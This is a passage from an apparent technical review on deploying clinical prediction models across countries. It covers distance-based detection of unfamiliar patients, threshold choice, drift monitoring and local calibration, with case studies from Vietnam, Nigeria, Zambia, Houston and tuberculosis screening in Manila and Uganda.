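| AUROC, UK model unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| AUROC, UK model after further training in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| AUROC, model trained only in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |

The unchanged model would have been dangerous for ruling out Covid-19 in Ho Chi Minh City. At a threshold chosen to catch 85% of cases, it caught 91% there but cleared only 14% of the patients without the disease. That means it cleared about 189 patients, about 125 of whom had Covid-19. In the UK, where Covid-19 was much rarer, more than 94% of the patients it cleared did not have the disease.

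The UK model did poorly in Vietnam partly because it had been moved, but also because the task was harder there. The UK data covered everyone admitted through an emergency department, whereas the Vietnamese data came from intensive-care patients, many of whom had other serious infections. Yang and colleagues point out that Covid-19 is harder to tell apart from bacterial pneumonia than from a broken leg. Even the model trained in Ho Chi Minh City had an AUROC of only 0.664 on later patients there.

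A Japanese model that predicts whether the brain will recover after a cardiac arrest outside hospital did no better than chance in Vietnam until researchers adapted it. According to Duke-NUS, the Singapore medical school whose researchers led the work, the model was built on data from 46,918 Japanese patients and tested on 243 in Vietnam. It distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients about 46% of the time before adaptation and about 80% of the time after. That description fits AUROCs of about 0.46 and 0.80, although Computer Weekly's *Transfer learning and governance help bridge healthcare AI divide* calls both figures accuracy.

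An AUROC below 0.5 suggests that the model ranked patients backwards, but 243 patients are too few to be sure. If 24 of them recovered well, for example, the 95% confidence interval around 0.46 would be about 0.34 to 0.58. For an AUROC of 0.80 it would be about 0.69 to 0.91, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Yang and colleagues and the team that adapted the Japanese model each moved a model from a high-income country to a lower-middle-income one, so neither test shows what happens in a low-income country.

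### Pregnant women in Nigeria

A model that identifies high-risk pregnancies was also transferred between continents, though not from a rich country to a poor one. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in which the model was trained on public Asian datasets and tested on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria. The model combines several algorithms, including random forests and support vector machines. Its inputs are age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose, body temperature and three variables calculated from the circulation measurements.

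| | Development data | Nigerian records |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (95% confidence interval) | 0.964 (0.955–0.972) | 0.865 (0.822–0.905) |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 0.957 | 0.745 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |

An AUROC of 0.865 is good, and higher than many hospital models achieve on data from their own hospitals, so "fail" in Yesil's title is too strong if we consider only how well the model ranks women by risk. But at a threshold that gives 80% specificity, the model misses about 26 of every 100 high-risk women, compared with 4 in the development data.

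Calibration deteriorated far more. The expected calibration error is the average gap between mean predicted risk and observed frequency across groups of patients with similar predicted risk, weighted by group size. A value of 0.234 means that predictions differed from observed frequencies by about 23 percentage points on average. Yesil reports that recalibration and simpler models, such as logistic regression, preserved performance better than the complex combination.

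The model did worst in the third of women with the highest blood glucose, about 127 people. Its AUROC there was 0.581, with a confidence interval from 0.430 to 0.732, so it may have been no better than chance. Among the women in this group who were not at high risk, it classed two-thirds as high-risk. Being in the top third for glucose doesn't mean a woman has diabetes, although Yesil describes this group as diabetic.

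Performance also varied with the training data. Models trained on a collection from the data-sharing sites Kaggle and UCI had an AUROC of 0.920 in Nigeria, compared with 0.816 for models trained on a collection from another site, Mendeley. Knowing only that a model was trained on Asian data is therefore not enough to predict how well it will transfer.

### A retinal model in Zambia

A model from Singapore kept its accuracy when it was tested in Zambia. Bellemo, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence using deep learning*, used it to screen photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for damage caused by diabetes. It had been trained on 76,370 photographs from 13,099 people with diabetes (Seminara, *Using AI to Screen for Diabetic Retinopathy in Africa*). The model detected both damage that needed referral and damage that threatened sight, and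 it graded photographs faster than people did. Krones and Walker (2024), in *From theoretical models to practical deployment*, cite this result as evidence that a well-developed model can remain effective in a poorer country.

Zambia had a great need for eye screening. Nova Hub's *POPULATION-BASED EYE SCREENING STUDY PUBLISHED IN THE LANCET* (2019) reports that the country had 3 ophthalmologists per million people, compared with 80 in a developed country. Nova Hub also describes Zambia as lower-middle-income at the time, so this study was not a test in a low-income country either.

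The task itself probably helped the eye model. Specialists grade diabetic eye damage from the photograph alone, so the same picture should get the same grade in Singapore and Zambia. Recovery after a cardiac arrest also depends on how quickly an ambulance arrives and on the care that follows, so concept shift is more likely between Japan and Vietnam. This explanation fits the difference between the two models' results, but one success and one failure are not enough to confirm it.

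### What a detector would have flagged

Yang and colleagues looked for differences between hospitals by plotting all the patients with Covid-19 using t-SNE, a method that places patients with similar data close together on a flat map. They did not test a detector. With the inputs that both countries recorded, the Vietnamese patients did not form separate clusters. The typical value of each of these inputs differed significantly between the hospitals, but as with the earlier blood test at two hospitals, such differences need not make individual patients stand out.

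A distance score based on these inputs might therefore have flagged few of the Vietnamese patients, even though the model performed close to chance. The evidence is indirect, because a two-dimensional map can hide differences that a Mahalanobis distance would detect, and this map did not include the patients without Covid-19.

When Yang and colleagues added inputs that the Vietnamese hospitals had not recorded, filling the gaps with values generated from similar UK patients, the Oxford patients now formed a separate cluster on the map. The researchers suggest that measuring devices or data processing might be responsible. With these inputs, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.91 at the other three UK hospital groups and no higher than 0.59 in Vietnam. A detector with Oxford as its reference set could have flagged patients from both the other UK groups and Vietnam, in which case its flags would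 not have shown where the model was unsafe.

Filling in missing values with UK values can also make the Vietnamese patients look closer to the training data than they are, as filling in urea did for the first patient in the kidney example.

A more basic problem, which both adapted models show, is that a model's predictions can improve while patients' distance from its original training data stays the same. Adaptation raised the Japanese model's AUROC from about 0.46 to about 0.80, but the patients' data did not change. A detector that used the raw inputs or a separate encoder, and kept the 46,918 Japanese patients as its reference set, would therefore have flagged the same people before and after adaptation.

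Measuring distance could still have helped the researchers learn why the Japanese model failed. A different recovery rate cannot by itself reduce the AUROC to chance. Either the link between the inputs and recovery was different in Vietnam, or the model was extrapolating to patients unlike those in Japan. If most of the Vietnamese patients were close to the Japanese ones, extrapolation would be unlikely to explain the failure, and they could focus on differences in care or in how hospitals recorded the data.

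A detector would also have helped find data errors. The lowest haemoglobin in the Vietnamese Covid-19 data was 11 grams per litre, which is barely compatible with life. Yang and colleagues suspect a typing error or a mix-up of units, since 11 grams per decilitre would be only mild anaemia. If the reference mean were 130 grams per litre with a standard deviation of 20, the recorded value would be about six standard deviations away and the corrected value, 110, only one. An error that large stands out clearly when a model has just 14 inputs, as this one does. But a detector would also flag the extreme white cell counts in the same data, some of which were genuine results from patients with lymphoma.

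A distance score is most likely to help with the Nigerian women who had high glucose, because they are probably far from the average on an input the detector can measure. Whether it would have flagged them depends on how much glucose varied in the Asian data. If many women there had equally high values, the Nigerian women would have had low distance scores, and the clinic would have received their poor predictions without a warning.

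The public datasets also need cleaning before they are used as a reference set. *Maternal health risk prediction in Bangladesh using machine learning* found 562 repeated readings in a collection of 1,014 records, probably the same Kaggle and UCI collection used in the Nigerian study. The Nigerian team removed 1,987 duplicates from its data. If a developer leaves duplicates in, many reference patients will have an exact copy at a distance of zero. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 would then make reference patients seem much closer together than they are, and a threshold based on their distances could flag far too many new patients.

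In Zambia, a detector might have raised mostly false alarms. The back of the eye tends to be darker in people with darker skin, and cameras differ between clinics. An embedding that captures colour could place Zambian photographs far from those taken in Singapore, even if the model grades the Zambian photographs correctly. If the clinic sent every flagged photograph to an ophthalmologist, it would lose much of the benefit of automated screening.

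### Adding a few patients to the reference set

If a detector flags most patients from one country, a developer may add some of them to the reference set. The detector will then flag fewer patients from that country, even if the model's predictions for them have not improved.

Suppose a single feature separates two groups of patients. It has a mean of 0 in group A and 3 in group B, with a variance of 1 in both. The detector flags anyone whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2.576, the 99% level for one normally distributed feature. If the reference set contains only group A, the detector flags 66% of group B.

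Now suppose that group B makes up 5% of the reference set. The mean rises to 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. The variance rises to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 3² = 1.43 because it includes the gap between the groups. The standard deviation is then 1.195, the upper limit moves to 0.15 + 2.576 × 1.195 = 3.23, and 41% of group B lies above it.

| Group B's share of the reference set | Upper limit | Group B flagged | Group A flagged |
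|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 66% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 2.72 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 3.23 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 3.77 | 22% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 4.62 | 5% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 6.14 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The mixed reference set no longer follows a normal distribution, so a threshold calculated for the 99% level may not flag exactly 1% of the set. If the developer instead chose the threshold that flags exactly 1% of the set that is 5% group B, the detector would flag only about 20% of group B.

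This calculation does not depend on the predictive model. If the developer changes only the reference set, every prediction stays the same, but over a third of the warnings for group B disappear.

Retraining on the mixed data may not help much either. Suppose 10% of group A and 30% of group B die, and the model doesn't use the feature that separates them. Trained on group A alone, it predicts an average risk of 10%. If group B makes up 5% of the training data, it predicts 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 11%, which underestimates group B's risk by 19 percentage points instead of 20. A model that uses the feature could learn more from the new patients, but with so few of them, the fit would still depend mainly on group A.

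Mixing datasets in the Nigerian study could have had a similar effect. Adding the Mendeley records to the reference set would make any women who resemble those records appear closer to it, even though models trained on the Mendeley records did worse in Nigeria than models trained on the Kaggle and UCI collection.

The opinion article *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that including more groups in the training data does not by itself make a model suitable for them, because local equipment, clinical practice and access to care also affect what the data mean. It describes a skin-disease model whose performance differed fairly little between groups where it was developed but much more at a remote dermatology clinic in Colombia. A developer who finds that a detector treats groups fairly in one country therefore can't assume that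 it will do so in another.

### Unequal flag rates

When a detector flags one group more often than another, the extra flags can be justified warnings or an unnecessary burden. Suppose a hospital has 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, and the detector's reference set contains only patients from group A. The detector flags 9 patients from group A and 66 from group B. The table compares two possible models, assuming that errors within each group are unrelated to distance.

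| | Model wrong for 10% of both groups | Model wrong for 10% of A and 40% of B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on group A / group B | 9 / 66 | 9 / 66 |
| Errors in group A / group B | 90 / 10 | 90 / 40 |
| Errors flagged in group A / group B | 1 / 7 | 1 / 26 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 10% | 36% |

With the first model, the flags are no better than picking patients at random, and group B gets most of the needless checks. With the second, the same flags catch about two-thirds of group B's errors. The flag rates are identical in both cases, so the hospital also needs to know the error rate in each group to tell whether the detector is helping.

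Needless checks are most burdensome where doctors are scarce. Krones and Walker report 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people in Africa, compared with 36.6 in Europe. They also mention that a model for reading Covid-19 CT scans in Ecuador stayed in use despite mixed performance because there was no alternative. A clinic like that may have nobody to review a flagged scan.

Tinco Aliaga and colleagues describe research in which models identified patients' race from chest X-rays, partly through exposure, contrast and positioning. If image embeddings capture these features, a distance score based on them could flag a group more often because of how its hospitals take X-rays, even when the group's disease looks the same as everyone else's.

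Neither the study by Yang and colleagues nor Yesil's account of the Nigerian study includes measured flag rates by country or national income. The intensive-care comparison by Azizmalayeri and colleagues comes closer because it covers ethnicity, but it used patients from US hospitals. With Caucasian patients as the reference group, the normalising flow had a modest AUROC of 0.61, but even that could mean a large difference in flag rates. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of the Caucasian patients would flag about 11% of the others.

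A developer could make the flag rates equal by giving each group its own mean and measuring every patient's distance from the nearest mean. In the two-group example, the detector would then flag about 1% of group B instead of 66%. If the model were wrong for 40% of group B, nearly all of those errors would reach clinicians without a flag.

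## Setting a threshold, acting on flags and watching for missed failures

Someone has to choose a cut-off before a distance score can produce a warning. The cut-off determines how many patients are flagged for review, and the hospital needs staff to do those reviews. It also needs a way to find wrong predictions among patients who were not flagged.

### Choosing the cut-off

Most researchers set the threshold at a percentile of the scores of familiar cases. At the 95th percentile, which Müller and Hein describe as typical in evaluations, the detector flags 5% of familiar patients. The scores must come from patients whose data the developer did not use to build the detector. In the liver tests by Woodland and colleagues, one program's new scans were so much farther from the training data than the training scans were that a threshold based on the training scores would have flagged practically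 all the new scans.

A percentile threshold controls only the rate of false flags. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that familiar cases are enough to control that rate, but balancing false flags against missed cases also requires unfamiliar examples. For instance, Park and colleagues' threshold kept false flags low but missed most of the unfamiliar skin photographs.

If the familiar cases belong to several classes, a single cut-off may flag almost no cases in one class and far too many in another. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) compared a single cut-off with a separate one for each class, using tissue slides from preclinical drug tests. Separate cut-offs gave the lowest false negative rate, 0.16%, but let 10.51% of unfamiliar abnormalities pass as known ones, compared with 0.69% for the single cut-off.

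A hospital can also calculate a cut-off from theory, without setting any patients aside. If the features follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-square distribution, and the cut-off that flags 1% of familiar patients is 9.21 for the two kidney tests and about 862 for an embedding with 768 features.

*Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, 2020) tested this method on photographs of manufactured goods, using the Mahalanobis distance to find defects. The threshold was meant to flag 0.3% of normal items but flagged between 5.8% and 44.7%, depending on the network and the features kept. The network with the best AUROC, 0.97, had the highest rate of false flags. The reference set already included altered copies of each image, and without them one network flagged 99.8% of normal items.

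The theory fails because real embeddings often contain more extreme values than a normal distribution would, as Müller and Hein found for several image networks. With 768 features, if the standard deviation of D² were 80 instead of 39, the 1% cut-off would flag about 12% of familiar patients. A hospital would have to check a theoretical cut-off on patients it had set aside, so it could use the 99th percentile of their D² values as the cut-off instead.

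Conformal p-values turn the percentile method into a formal guarantee without assuming a normal distribution. The hospital sets aside n familiar patients, called the calibration set, and compares each new patient's distance with theirs:

p = (1 + number of calibration patients with an equal or larger distance) / (n + 1)

If three of 99 calibration patients are at least as far from the training data as a new patient, the new patient's p-value is (3 + 1)/100, or 0.04. A hospital that flags everyone with a p-value of 0.05 or less will flag at most 5% of familiar patients on average. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is an average over many possible calibration sets, whereas a hospital has only one. If many hospitals each used 99 calibration patients, about 44% of them would have a true false-flag rate above 5%, and one in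 twenty would have a rate above 9%.

Bates and colleagues and *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) both describe stricter cut-offs that keep the false-alarm rate below a target with a stated probability. With 99 calibration patients, a hospital that wanted to be at least 90% sure of staying below 5% would flag only patients with a p-value of 0.02 or less, and would therefore miss more of the unfamiliar patients. Very small calibration sets can also rule out strict cut-offs. With 30 scans, the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or about 0.032, so a cut-off of 0.01 would never flag anyone.

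These guarantees hold only while familiar patients keep resembling the calibration set. If a new scanner shifts everyone's distances, the false-flag rate changes too. Letting the detector update itself with recent cases is risky because misjudged cases can enter its reference data and reinforce the mistake. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), such updates lowered the AUROC by as much as 0.163 compared with leaving the detector alone. The paper proposes a label-free recalibration method that kept false flags within the limit in all 1,695 tests with drift, but its median detection rate was only 67% of what an ideal cut-off would have achieved.

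None of these methods uses information about wrong predictions. A hospital that has collected labelled failures can choose the cut-off that best separates them from successes, for instance by maximising Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). This is the most direct approach to failure detection, but it requires enough failures to learn from.

### A liver program in routine use

In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) set thresholds in this way for a program already in use at MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Houston. The program, which outlines the liver on CT scans, consists of five copies of nnU-Net and was trained on 2,840 scans.

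The researchers used one scan per patient. They set the thresholds on 400 patients, then tested them on another 400 internal patients and on 100 external patients scanned at 69 sites in seven countries. An outline counted as a failure if it needed edits on at least 10% of the slices that show the liver. The program failed on 52 patients in the threshold-setting group (13%), 13 in the internal test group (3%) and 5 in the external test group (5%). It most often failed by outlining too little of an enlarged left lobe. Other failures involved many cysts or tumours, or a distended stomach.

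The study compared six failure scores, none of which measures distance from the training data. Softmax confidence, temperature scaling and the energy score use only the program's raw outputs. Temperature scaling divides these outputs by a constant before applying the softmax, and the energy score combines them without turning them into probabilities.

Ensembling, pairwise Dice and pairwise surface Dice all compare the five copies. Ensembling measures their uncertainty at each point in the scan. Pairwise Dice calculates the Dice score between each pair of the five outlines and averages the ten results. Pairwise surface Dice, which Bennett and colleagues introduced, does the same with the share of each outline's surface that lies within 2 millimetres of the other's. It measures agreement at the edge of the liver, where an error can leave the overall volume almost unchanged.

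| Score | Internal: sensitivity / specificity | Internal AUROC | External: sensitivity / specificity | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.54 / 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Energy | 0.31 / 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.15 / 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.20 / 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Ensembling | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Pairwise Dice | 0.85 / 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.76 | 1.00 |
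| Pairwise surface Dice | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.77 | 1.00 |

Pairwise surface Dice caught all 13 internal failures. With a specificity of 0.88, it also flagged about 46 of the 387 good outlines, so roughly one flag in five marked a real failure. In the external test, with the same threshold, it caught all 5 failures and flagged about 22 of the 95 good outlines. The share of good outlines flagged nearly doubled, from 12% to 23%.

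The perfect sensitivities are less certain than they look because they come from so few failures. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00 because its method resamples the observed cases, and resampling 13 caught failures can never produce a missed one. An exact 95% interval has a lower limit of 75% for 13 out of 13 failures caught, and 48% for 5 out of 5.

The test failures may also have been easier to catch. Pairwise surface Dice had a J of 0.64 on the patients used to set its threshold and 0.88 on the internal test, although a threshold normally does worse on new data. One radiologist labelled the outlines in the first group, whereas a test outline counted as a failure only if at least two of three readers rejected it. That radiologist alone would have rejected 10% of the internal outlines and 12% of the external ones. The majority vote probably removed many borderline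 failures, which are the hardest to detect.

Youden's J also gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity, so the weight of a missed failure relative to a false flag depends on how common failures are. In the threshold-setting group, with 52 failures and 348 good outlines, one missed failure counted as much as about seven false flags. In the internal test, where failures were rarer, it would have counted as much as about 30. A hospital that can say how many needless checks it would accept to avoid one missed failure should use that number to choose its threshold instead.

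### What to do with a flag

Withholding the prediction suits an abdominal scan sent to a lung program, but not the earlier patient with a heart rate of 190. It looks like the safest response, but it could delay that patient's treatment.

Sending the case to a clinician avoids that problem but takes time. If checking a liver outline takes five minutes, checking the 59 scans flagged in Bennett and colleagues' internal test would take about five hours, compared with 33 hours for all 400 scans. That is a good use of time for a hospital with radiologists. A clinic without one could only refer the patient elsewhere or leave the flagged scan unchecked, and it would face that choice for 27 of every 100 scans if the program flagged them at the same rate as in the external test.

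A hospital can also switch to a simpler rule for flagged patients, such as a standard bedside risk score. That helps only if the rule does better than the model on those patients, so the rule needs local testing as much as the model does. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model was wrong for 20 of the 50 it flagged. A rule that is wrong for 30% of them would reduce the errors to 15, but one that is wrong for half would increase them to 25.

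The easiest response to a flag is to show the prediction with a warning and let the clinician decide. Its value depends on how clinicians react. One danger is too many alerts, which nurses at Michigan complained about with sepsis warnings. Another is that high confidence scores can increase trust in a prediction, as they did in a survey by Park and colleagues.

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in Manila with ten health workers who used software that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. They knew that the software could match human readers on average, but disagreements on individual X-rays still reduced their confidence in it. One rated their confidence at 70 out of 100 because the software had passed some X-rays on which "we can clearly see that there is something there".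 Another was glad that the radiologist could overrule the software.

Staff became more confident as they gained experience, saw the project's own results and helped adjust the threshold. The interviews concerned a disease score, and nobody compared decisions with and without a warning, so they are only indirect evidence of how clinicians would treat a distance flag. They still suggest that a hospital should show staff how often its flags turn out to be right.

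A warning may also be more useful if it shows where the problem is. For one liver scan with extensive tumours, Bennett and colleagues coloured the areas of high uncertainty, which marked parts of the liver that the program had missed. A radiologist could go straight to those areas, whereas a single distance for the whole scan doesn't show where to look.

### Comparing several versions of a model

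A distance score can't flag a wrong prediction for a patient who resembles those in the training data, but disagreement between copies of the model sometimes can. Developers train several copies from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. The copies tend to agree when the training data clearly support one answer.

Suppose five copies predict a patient's risk of death as 9%, 10%, 10%, 11% and 12%. For a second patient they predict 5%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The second patient's average, 28%, looks as precise as any other prediction, but the spread shows that the training data were not enough to determine the risk. The copies can disagree this much even if the second patient is close to the reference set, because similar patients there may have had very different outcomes.

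Comparing the copies' predictions will not reveal a mistake that all the copies have learned. In the earlier X-ray example, five copies trained at the specialist hospital would all overestimate the risk at the community clinic. Copies can also give similar predictions for absurd inputs, such as the extreme values in the tests by Ulmer and colleagues.

Another obstacle is that five copies take about five times as much computing as one. The Houston liver program already ran all five to produce its outline, so comparing them added little computing. A hospital that has bought a single model would need the developer to supply the other copies.

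### Monitoring many patients at once

A hospital can test whether a batch of recent patients differs from earlier ones, instead of judging each patient separately. These drift tests don't require outcomes. Some train a classifier to tell recent patients from earlier ones and raise an alarm if it succeeds. Others use the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Like a distance score, a drift test can raise an alarm when the model's predictions are no worse than before.

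Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed a monitor called D3M that tries to raise an alarm only when performance falls. It begins with a network whose last layer can produce many plausible versions of the model. The developer then draws many random batches of familiar patients and, for each version k, calculates how often its predictions ŷ differ from the main model's predictions ȳ in a batch of m patients:

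disagreement(k) = (number of patients with ŷ ≠ ȳ) / m

The developer records the largest disagreement in each batch. At the hospital, D3M calculates the same number for a batch of new patients and raises an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded values. For example, if the version that disagrees most with the main model does so on 6 of 50 patients, the batch scores 0.12. D3M raises an alarm if 90% of the familiar batches scored 0.10 or lower. The hospital doesn't need the training data for this, which makes D3M more practical than many competing methods.

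Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart disease records from different hospitals and on lymph node slides. Both tests used shifts known to harm the model. The table shows the share of batches that set off an alarm, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%.

| Monitor | Heart records, batches of 10 / 20 / 50 | Lymph node slides, batches of 10 / 20 / 50 |
|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.38 / 0.25 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.93 / 0.99 |
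| Detectron | 0.24 / 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 0.96 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.13 / 0.32 / 0.64 | 0.14 / 0.26 / 0.82 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.11 / 0.36 / 0.66 | 0.16 / 0.40 / 0.89 |
| Classifier telling old from new | 0.15 / 0.51 / 0.98 | 0.11 / 0.59 / 0.59 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.09 / 0.12 / 0.27 | 0.42 / 0.62 / 0.69 |

With batches of ten, the relative Mahalanobis distance raised barely more alarms than it would have with no change in the data. With batches of 50, it performed similarly to D3M on both datasets. Detectron, an older disagreement method, was usually better than D3M, but it needs the training data and has to retrain the model at the hospital. D3M was also erratic on the heart records, where its detection rate with batches of 50 had a standard deviation of 0.33 across ten runs.

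In a further test, closer to hospital use, the researchers trained a model on general internal medicine admissions from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed in later years, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other monitors. They then trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients of other ages. Performance fell markedly, and all the monitors raised alarms.

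D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data and outcomes change, and nobody can check those assumptions without outcomes. In the earlier example of a drug that halves deaths from an infection, all versions of the model would agree as much as before, so D3M would not detect the change.

Hospitals that already calculate conformal p-values can combine them to test a whole batch, but Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, needs a simple correction. Bates and colleagues showed that the uncorrected method raises too many false alarms because every p-value depends on the same calibration patients. If the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, an uncorrected test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 20.5%.

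### Checking a local sample

To learn how often the model is wrong, a hospital has to compare some predictions with outcomes or expert judgements. Many of those cases should be a random sample of unflagged patients, because checking only flagged patients would miss errors among the rest. In the earlier example, 80 of the 950 unflagged predictions were wrong. A random sample of 100 unflagged predictions would therefore contain about eight errors, and the chance of finding none would be well below one in a thousand.

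A sample with no errors gives only an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − r)^n. For 100 cases and an error rate of 3%, that chance is 0.97^100, or about 5%. A hospital that finds no errors in 100 cases can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. To lower that limit to 1%, it would need about 300 cases without an error.

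The uncertainty is much greater for small groups. If ten of the 100 sampled patients come from a minority group and the model is right about all ten, its error rate in that group could be as high as 26%. A hospital worried about a group should sample more patients from it, especially if the training data included few of them.

Collecting failures is slow when the model is good. Bennett and colleagues needed three expert readers and 400 scans to find 13 failures, and they warn that a hospital may have to repeat the work whenever the developer updates the model. Simulation can help a hospital decide what to look for. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes a program that alters test images to imitate local conditions. Modest changes in brightness lowered a melanoma classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. Knowing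 this, a clinic could photograph its initial sample of patients under its own lights and check those cases first.

### Calibrating tuberculosis software

Tuberculosis screening is a good practical example of local calibration. Software scores each chest X-ray for signs of the disease, and people who score above a threshold give sputum for a laboratory test. Choosing this threshold raises the same problems as choosing one for distance from the training data.

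Carnimeo and colleagues worked with a mobile screening project in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. Before the project introduced software that scores X-rays from 0 to 100, radiologists had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for testing. The team ran the software on the same 641 X-rays. The 224th highest score was 27.03, so a threshold near 27 would have referred as many people as the radiologists did. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to catch more cases.

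The referral rate also could not exceed about 35%, because the project screened up to 87 people a day and the laboratory could take only 30 referrals a day from it. In the first two weeks the rate reached 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. Nearly eight months later, they found that only 7 of 473 sputum samples from people who had scored between 28 and 31 had tested positive, so they raised the threshold again, to 32.

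The table shows how different thresholds would have performed over those eight months.

| Threshold | Sputum samples to test | Cases found | Cases missed compared with 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 26 |
| 60 (the manufacturer's recommendation) | 639 | 252 | 88 |

The manufacturer's threshold would have missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 26%. The true share may be higher because few people who scored below 28 had a laboratory test. One of the 53 samples from people who scored 24 to 27 was positive. That rate is similar to the rate for scores of 28 to 31, but one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

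*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the untested people matter. The researchers screened 52,835 people in Uganda with a different product, which gives scores from 0 to 1. For most of the study, they asked for sputum from anyone scoring at least 0.1, so they had to assume how many people below 0.1 had tuberculosis to estimate the software's sensitivity.

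| Threshold | Sensitivity if 0.1% of people below 0.1 have tuberculosis | Sensitivity if 0.3% do | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the manufacturer's recommendation) | 79.1% | 65.6% | 94.8% |
| 0.1 | 89.9% | 74.5% | about 84% |

The two assumptions differ by only two people in a thousand, but 43,886 people scored below 0.1, so the first implies roughly 44 undetected cases and the second 132, compared with the 382 that testing found. A hospital that never checks its unflagged patients has the same difficulty, because even a very low error rate among many unflagged patients can add up to more errors than the detector catches.

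Sung and colleagues also tried separate thresholds by age and sex. Men had tuberculosis about four times as often as women, and older people more often had abnormal X-rays for other reasons. A 2% chance of a positive test corresponded to a score of 0.47 for a man under 40 and 0.89 for a woman of 40 or over. Separate thresholds raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. The same score can still mean different risks in different groups, and a programme can allow for this once it has local test results.

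A threshold doesn't necessarily carry over to the next version of the software either. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists software version among the things that can change performance, along with age, sex and clinical setting. In Manila, experts told the team that version 7 of its software would probably need a lower threshold than version 6. A hospital would also have to recalibrate a distance score after an update, because the updated network produces different embeddings.

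### What regulators and WHO ask for

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) maintains a conditional recommendation that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. WHO (2021) rated the certainty of the evidence as low. In June 2025 WHO approved six products, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

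WHO advises each programme to set a sensitivity target and calibrate the threshold on local data, rather than treat the manufacturer's threshold as universal, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*. *Validating the effectiveness of an AI algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* reports that WHO's handbook also calls for calibration to reflect the range of X-ray findings in the target population, both with and without tuberculosis. The toolkit *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* explains how to run a full calibration study. Carnimeo and colleagues call such a study the most rigorous approach but say that it may take more time, money and research staff than some programmes have.

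In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime. The AI Act contains a similar duty for high-risk AI systems and also requires their training and test data to take account of the system's intended geographical and clinical setting. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has moved them to December 2027 and August 2028.

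The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out most of its expectations for AI devices in guidance, which does not legally bind manufacturers. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asks them to show that their data represent the intended patients, report performance in relevant subgroups and give details of any plan to monitor performance once the device is in use. Kuhn and Buettner overstate the requirements in both the EU and the US when they write that the AI Act and FDA guidance "now mandate" systematic auditing.

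Neither the EU laws nor the FDA draft specifically requires a detector that flags unfamiliar patients. Both focus on the manufacturer's intended patients in those markets, so a clinic in Zambia that imports an approved model can't assume that anyone has tested it on patients like its own. WHO's advice to calibrate locally covers only the tuberculosis software.
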